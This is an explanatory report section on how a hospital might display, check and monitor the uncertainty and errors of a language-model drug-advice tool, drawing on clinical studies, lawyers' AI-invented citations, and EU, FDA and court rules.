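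The models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 75–78%. The participants' estimates had an AUROC of 59–60%, which means much of the information in the models did not reach the participants. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, ranking the hospital's answers at that lower AUROC would put about 15 of the 50 wrong answers among the 200 least trusted, compared with 26 at an AUROC of 75%. On the exam questions, the participants also thought the models were right much more often than they were.

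In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers trusted answers less when the opening phrase expressed less certainty. They also trusted longer explanations more, although these did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the answer and its certainty). A tool that adds three paragraphs of pharmacology to every dose may therefore increase readers' trust without helping them recognize a wrong dose.

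Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better. This improvement was simulated from existing responses, and nobody used a tool that chose its phrases this way. The models are also out of date, though people's reactions to "I am not sure" have probably changed less than the models have.

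A tool that uses such phrases needs to choose the right one. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested whether nine language models could do this. Each model received 100 sets of predicted probabilities for events such as a flood or an allergic reaction. For each set, it picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. A model scored close to 1 if its phrases followed the order of the numbers and covered the full range.

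GPT-5.4, the best model, scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its phrases were on average within about eight percentage points of the values experts attach to them. It scored only 0.37 on uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40, because they all kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving the models the summary figures directly did not help.

The low scores on uncertainty are partly due to the test's design. Even the widest set of predictions had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points. A person might reasonably call all 100 sets "somewhat certain", but the scoring penalised a model that never chose "completely uncertain". When the researchers measured uncertainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The study also had no human participants, so it did not test how readers would interpret the phrases.

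The hospital can avoid most of this problem. Its software already has a corrected confidence score and can use it to select the phrase from a fixed table instead of asking the model to write one. The team should also remove the model's own "I am sure" from the reply, because a clinician may otherwise see two conflicting signals.

### Comparing ways to show uncertainty

Citations have the strongest measured link with reliance on an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

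Chanda and colleagues write as if the apparent support caused these changes, but their study design can't establish that. The physicians rated the sources themselves, and a physician already persuaded by an answer may judge its source more generously. The comparison for wrong answers also rests on only 48 cases. Still, CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. Reading the source is therefore worthwhile, as long as the clinician remembers that a passage can seem to support a wrong answer.

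There is only modest evidence that listing alternative answers reduces overconfidence, although a list does remind the reader that the tool may be wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice (95% interval −4.0 to 9.0). Physicians who saw a standard single answer were 5.0 points more accurate (−1.8 to 11.8). Both intervals include zero, and they overlap so much that neither format is clearly better. The list also seems to have been marked generously, since a case counted as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere in the top five.

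Highlighting doubtful claims, such as a dose, would direct a hurried reader to them instead of the whole reply. The nearest evidence in these studies is discouraging. *AI Consilium* summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. This evidence is indirect because those visuals explained the advice, whereas a highlight would warn about it.

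| Display | Measured effect on readers | Sensible use in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Less certain wording lowered trust, and matching it to the model's confidence improved judgement (Steyvers and colleagues) | A fixed phrase that software selects from the corrected score |
| Number | Not tested in these trials | Next to the phrase, as a frequency |
| Longer explanation | More trust, no better judgement (Steyvers and colleagues) | Hidden until the clinician asks for it |
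| Alternative answers | No clear gain over no advice | When the patient's details leave several options open |
| Highlighted claims | Not tested in these trials | On doses and conditions with low scores, after a local test |
| Source to open | More acceptance of right and wrong answers when the source seemed supportive (Chanda and colleagues) | The exact passage next to the claim |

The main reason to give a number is that it has one meaning, while readers interpret "likely" in quite different ways. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with weak numeracy often misread probabilities, and doctors also struggle with them. "About 8 in 10 answers like this were right" may be easier to use than "confidence 0.82", and it makes clear that the figure describes a group of past answers.

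### When professionals don't check

Court records show that people also fail to check model output outside the laboratory. Lawyers keep citing invented cases in court filings, even though looking up a case is among the easiest checks to make and they must answer for what they file.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, collects court decisions that deal with such material and had counted 1,455 by 17 May 2026 in *AI Hallucination Cases*. In June, the Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) put the number at 1,600, from 35 countries. In the latest count, on 12 October, the legal data company Vaquill found 2,184 cases on Charlotin's page, 1,492 of them from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587.

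The database shows that the failure is widespread and affects trained professionals too. It can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Even the count of known cases varies by source. In early June, UNC Law Library found 797 American cases with a warning label on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis, while Charlotin had 1,058.

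Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Vaquill counts 14 American entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The rise could be due to more use of AI, more careless use or more alert judges. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more, but judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them, and some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet.

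Individual cases are more informative about why checks fail. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla examined a brief that the lawyer Steven Feldman had filed in a New York trademark dispute in June 2025. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Feldman had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a law library, but told the judge that he "didn't have the time".

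If these three reviews had each independently caught 60% of the errors, only 6.4% (0.4³) would have remained. That calculation doesn't hold when reviewers share a weakness, and none of the reviews replaced reading the cases. Feldman suggested that the AI review had introduced some of the errors, though Failla did not believe his account of how that happened. A hospital also lacks three independent checks if its second language model, pharmacist and nurse all rely on the same outdated guideline.

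A lawyer for another defendant found the problem within two days of the filing. He reported at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real cases that did not contain the quotations Feldman had attributed to them. He had more reason to look for mistakes than Feldman, who had reason to want the filing finished. After receiving warnings, Feldman filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026 the judge entered default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered payment of $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to the National Law Review (2026).

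The Straits Times describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. Checking one version of an answer gives no evidence about the next, so a tool that regenerates an answer after a complaint has to repeat the whole check on the new one.

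Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that cited a nonexistent decision and included invented extracts from a law and statements by fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool in preparing the draft, which the court then issued. An appeals court moved the case to another judge in October 2026.

### Designing a check that catches errors

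People are most likely to check an answer when checking takes much less work than answering the question from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. The hospital's screen should therefore show the guideline passage itself, since few nurses will search a linked 90-page guideline between patients. It should also show the age, weight and kidney function that the tool assumed. Ordinary software should do the arithmetic and display each step.

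The tool can also prompt clinicians to record their own judgement before it shows an answer. This alone does not prevent over-reliance. In the CORA study, the physicians had all recorded an answer first, yet they abandoned a right one in 17 of the 48 cases where the tool was wrong. The Everett trial found gains whether the tool was used as a first or a second opinion, so it offers no strong reason to insist on one order.

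The stronger argument for recording a first answer is that it exposes disagreements the hospital can act on. In the CORA study, the physician and the tool disagreed in at least 219 of the 736 decisions. Those decisions included at least 48 of the tool's 92 errors and 171 of the physicians' 215. If a third person had resolved every disagreement correctly, at most 44 decisions (6%) would have been wrong, compared with 17.4% when the physicians decided alone after seeing CORA's answer. A real third person would resolve some disagreements incorrectly, but could still prevent many errors.

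At the hospital, referring every disagreement could easily exceed the pharmacists' limit of 200 questions a week. The hospital could use this rule only for the most dangerous questions, such as infusion rates for children. The clinician would enter a rate before seeing the tool's, and if the two differed by more than an agreed margin, a pharmacist would decide the rate. Many clinicians will ask because they have no idea of the answer, and the form should let them say so, because forced guesses would produce meaningless disagreements. These clinicians are also the most likely to need a pharmacist, since the physicians in the CORA study caught errors only when they already knew the answer.

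The hospital has to allow time for checking. If clinicians see 800 answers a week and spend two minutes checking each, checking takes almost 27 hours a week (invented figures). A business case that counts the time the tool saves but leaves out those hours is accurate only if nobody checks. The hospital can reduce the burden by asking for a quick look at answers that could do little harm if wrong, and a full check of doses for children or patients with failing kidneys. It can also use the tool's log to see whether clinicians open the sources and how long they spend on them. An average of four seconds on a page of dosing rules would be a warning that they aren't reading it.

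Finally, the team should measure its own catch rate. In a training session, well away from real patients, clinicians can review a set of answers that includes errors of the kinds the tool actually makes, such as outdated doses and missing conditions. Planting only absurd doses would make the check look better than it is. If they catch 36 of 60 planted errors, the rate is 60% with a margin of about 12 points either way. A tool with 5% wrong answers would then leave somewhere between 1.4% and 2.6%, and probably more on a busy night, when nobody has told the staff that it is a test. The team should also count how many right answers the clinicians reject. If they replaced 4% of the 950 right answers with wrong ones, they would add 38 errors while removing 30. (All these figures are invented too.)

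## Monitoring the system and meeting legal duties

A tool that passed every test at launch can get worse when the developer replaces the model, a guideline changes or clinicians start asking harder questions. Many hospitals would be slow to notice. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and that most of these had no continuous check for drift, a gradual change in performance. Hospitals also have few proven monitoring schemes to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only a small number of studies of live monitoring, mostly in radiology and similar services.

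### Errors that nobody reports

The cheapest way to look for errors is to wait for clinicians to flag them. Suppose the hospital's tool shows 3,200 answers in four weeks and 40 of them, or 1.25%, are wrong. Clinicians flag 30 answers, and the pharmacists find that eight of those are wrong. Dividing 8 by 3,200 gives an error rate of 0.25%, a fifth of the true rate. Dividing 8 by the 30 flagged answers gives 27%, which is far too high. A random sample of 400 answers would contain about five wrong ones, so on average it gives the right rate. (These figures are invented.)

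Flags also miss errors that users don't recognise. For example, a clinician who believes an outdated dose is correct has no reason to report it.

In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) report that users of a language model in one medical centre's records system gave a thumbs up or down to only 1,196 of their 74,729 interactions with it (1.6%). Residents used the model often but seldom rated it, while nurses gave ratings much more often. The published results imply that about 39% of the ratings in the test period were thumbs down. If that share held throughout, users rejected about 470 answers, or 0.6% of all interactions. One could therefore calculate a "failure rate" of either 39% or 0.6% from the same log, but neither is an error rate, because users also reject correct answers that don't suit them.

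The pattern is similar for AI scribes, which turn a consultation into medical notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), 415 of 470 physicians submitted no feedback, and one submitted 151 entries. Ontario's auditor general tested 20 scribes on simulated consultations, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. According to TVN24's *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy*, the health ministry replied that about 5,000 doctors used such systems and that it knew of no harm to patients, but this is weak evidence of safety if most doctors never report anything.

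### Errors found after launch in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has one of the best-documented deployments. From February 2024, its clinicians could click a button in the patient's record to get a language model's advice. Soon after launch, Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025).

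A larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), reported less reassuring results. A panel of trained Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 randomly sampled consultations from July to September 2024, when the tool ran on GPT-4o. They found invented or inaccurate content in 50 answers (3.4%) and potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), including 37 with major safety concerns. In one answer, the model misinterpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. The same physicians judged 99% of the answers to be in line with local guidelines, so a monthly report that tracked only guideline agreement would not have shown these problems.

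Chance alone can't explain why the first review found no harmful answers. If 7.8% of answers had been harmful by the first team's standard, a sample of 99 usable cases would have contained none about three times in 10,000. The two reviews probably defined harm differently. If the first review counted only major concerns, at a rate of 2.5%, its chance of finding none was about 8%. Judgements also varied within the panel, since one physician contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up found no patient whom the advice had harmed. A hospital should therefore have people outside the team that runs the tool mark some answers, and should settle the definition of harm before they start.

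Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). They followed helpful advice that would have reduced an existing risk much less often, in about 22% of cases. A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence that a tool's advice is good.

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that checks each visit automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue. The model's instructions now included a summary of relevant guidelines, and the team adjusted the alert thresholds after early versions raised too many red alerts. Korom and colleagues attribute the redesign mainly to low use of the first version. The physicians' review cannot have prompted the redesign, because recruitment of the panel began only at the end of January.

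Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the new version in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Reviewers rated 42 of 1,000 outputs with red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This rate cannot be compared with the earlier 7.8% because it covers only red alerts and a different panel rated them. The researchers also found that a configuration error had given some clinicians in the control group access to the tool, which no review of answers would reveal. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial, an arrangement that hospitals could copy.

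User feedback did lead directly to repairs in another deployment. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analysed 107 comments and found that the most common complaint, in 42 of them, was that the agent failed to produce structured actions for the patient's chart. Engineers changed the software, and error reports fell from 78.6% of feedback in September to 30.0% in December. These percentages don't measure how much the agent's error rate fell, because they are shares of the comments and could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December.

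In public administration, an error can last for years if nobody tests for it. Canada's tax agency launched a chatbot called Charlie in February 2020. Five years later, the auditor general asked it six tax questions and it answered two correctly, while other public chatbots answered five correctly, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result prompted scrutiny in Parliament. Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, a news digest, reports that the agency has since moved Charlie to generative AI, that the new version was about 90% accurate before release, and that there is no confirmed figure from real use.

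### A monitoring plan for the hospital tool

For each question, the hospital should log the user's role and ward, the versions of the model and its instructions, the search query, and the documents found with their version dates. It should also log the draft answer, the raw and corrected confidence scores, whether the tool answered, abstained or referred the question, and what the clinician did next. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a record of who approved each change, including emergency fixes. Without this record, a safety office that notices a cluster of errors months later can't tell which version caused them.

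The table gives triggers that the team could agree on before launch. (All figures in the plan are invented.)

| What to watch | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Any change | Repeat the full test before clinicians see the new version |
| Sources | A publisher's version is newer than the stored one | Withhold answers that rely on the old version |
| Questions asked | Children's share rises from 5% to 10% | Audit more of these answers and check their calibration |
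| Abstentions and referrals | Combined share moves from 20% to below 15% or above 25% | Check the search, the documents and the score |
| Overrides | Rate halves within a month | Test clinicians again with planted errors |
| Random audit | 10 or more errors in 400 answers | Find the cause and recalibrate the score |
| Random audit | 16 or more errors in 400 answers | Stop use |
| Any source | One error that could have seriously harmed a patient | Stop that type of question until the team has found the cause |

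Every four weeks, pharmacists would check 400 answers picked at random from all those shown, and another 100 about patients in high-risk groups, such as children. The team should report the extra 100 separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. At five minutes each, the 500 checks would take about 42 hours, which the hospital would have to fund in addition to the referrals.

If the true error rate stays at 1.25%, an audit has about a 3% chance of finding ten or more errors. If the rate doubles, that chance rises to slightly more than 50% for one audit, and to about 80% for at least one of two audits. If the confidence score stops working altogether and the rate returns to 5%, an audit will almost certainly find at least ten errors and has about an 85% chance of finding at least 16.

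Reaching ten errors doesn't by itself show that the score needs recalibrating. The team can compare the count with the number that the corrected scores cᵢ predicted for the same answers:

expected errors = Σ (1 − cᵢ)

If the audit finds 14 errors and the scores predicted 13, the scores are working but clinicians are asking harder questions, so the team should reconsider the threshold. If the scores predicted five, they are too high, but the team should look for a shared cause before lowering them. When ten of the 14 errors come from one outdated guideline, replacing it is better than lowering every score.

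An audit of 400 answers will usually miss dangerous errors that occur once in 1,000. Automatic checks can cover every answer, but they also miss errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the work of clinical agents. A rule-based program caught 71% of them, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% but missed all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A hospital should plant such omissions when it tests its automatic checks.

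The monthly report should also count wrong answers that include a citation. *Detecting Citation Veneer* warns that conventional dashboards often show accuracy and citation quality separately, which can hide answers that look well sourced but are wrong.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests a "silent mode" for AI judges, in which the software processes real cases but nobody sees its output. The hospital can run a new version of its model this way for a few weeks. It can also store the model's hidden answer to each referred question and compare it with the pharmacist's to see whether the tool refers too many questions.

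Each error needs someone to fix it. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts symptoms from a message and rules written by clinicians decide whether it is an emergency. Clinicians correct faulty rules, and engineers help correct faulty extraction. In one extraction error, the model recorded a mother's hypothetical question about her unborn baby as her own symptom. Hospitals should also report serious errors to outside organisations. The patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

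### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main accuracy duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second. The hospital's tool would probably fall under the 2028 date if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs outside assessment, although medical-device law is already in force.

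Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider is roughly the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its name on it. Article 13 requires this information in the instructions for use, along with foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. A provider that publishes only an overall figure may therefore fail to meet this requirement if the tool is much less accurate for children.

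Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer, which is the organisation using the system, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that use as instructed may create a risk to health or safety, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

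These articles do not set a maximum error rate, specify how many errors overseers must catch, or require a confidence score, calibration or random audits. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps, but for now the hospital has to choose its own figures and be able to defend them.

### The FDA's position on decision support

In the United States, the first question is whether the tool is a medical device. FDA's final guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains which programs a 2016 law excludes from that category. To be excluded, a program must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the program.

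The guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. Covington (2026) says the FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises companies to expect regulation if their software gives time-critical directives or hides its logic, and notes that the guidance isn't binding. An answer about taking an antibiotic with food, shown next to the guideline passage, could therefore fall outside device regulation, but an infusion rate for an emergency probably would not.

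None of the four conditions limits a program's error rate or requires a measure of uncertainty. The independent review condition requires only that the program enable such review, so a program can meet it even if clinicians seldom catch its mistakes. Given how often physicians accepted CORA's wrong answers and Penda's clinicians accepted harmful advice, a hospital should not treat exemption as evidence of safety.

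### Court rules on citations

Courts have stricter requirements for individual citations. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court since 15 June 2026 represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Greenspoon Marder, a law firm, says this includes people who represent themselves. According to LexBlog (2026), New York's Part 161, in force since 1 June, lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to verify independently that a filing contains no invented cases, statutes or citations.

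UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) explains that many federal judges' orders on AI refer to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer certifies after reasonable inquiry that legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it, and that factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. This requirement is broader than Florida's new sentence, because a real and correctly cited case may still not support the argument.

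These rules do not permit any invented citations, even from a tool that is right 99% of the time. They do not require the lawyer to use a particular method of checking or to report the tool's confidence.

### Who answers for a wrong output

Suppose the hospital's tool gives an outdated dose and a nurse follows it. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the provider is responsible for the system's accuracy and design, and the deployer for its use and monitoring. The hospital may be both, because it built the tool around a rented model and put it into service under its own name. The model's developer has separate duties, such as supplying documentation, but does not automatically become the provider of the drug tool. The oversight duties in Article 26 apply to the hospital as an organisation, so it can't meet them just by telling nurses to be careful.

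FDA rules make the manufacturer responsible for a device. If a tool is exempt, those rules make no one responsible for its error rate, but clinicians still have their professional duties. The same gap appeared in the Kenyan trial, where the national device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit and clinicians kept full responsibility for their patients. In court, the person who signs a filing is responsible for it, whichever company made the tool.

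Other laws and contracts, not these rules, determine who compensates an injured patient. The hospital's contract with the developer should require advance notice of model changes, access to the old version while the hospital tests the new one, and prompt reports of known faults. Notice is needed because clinicians can check a dose against a guideline but have no way to discover that the developer has changed the model.
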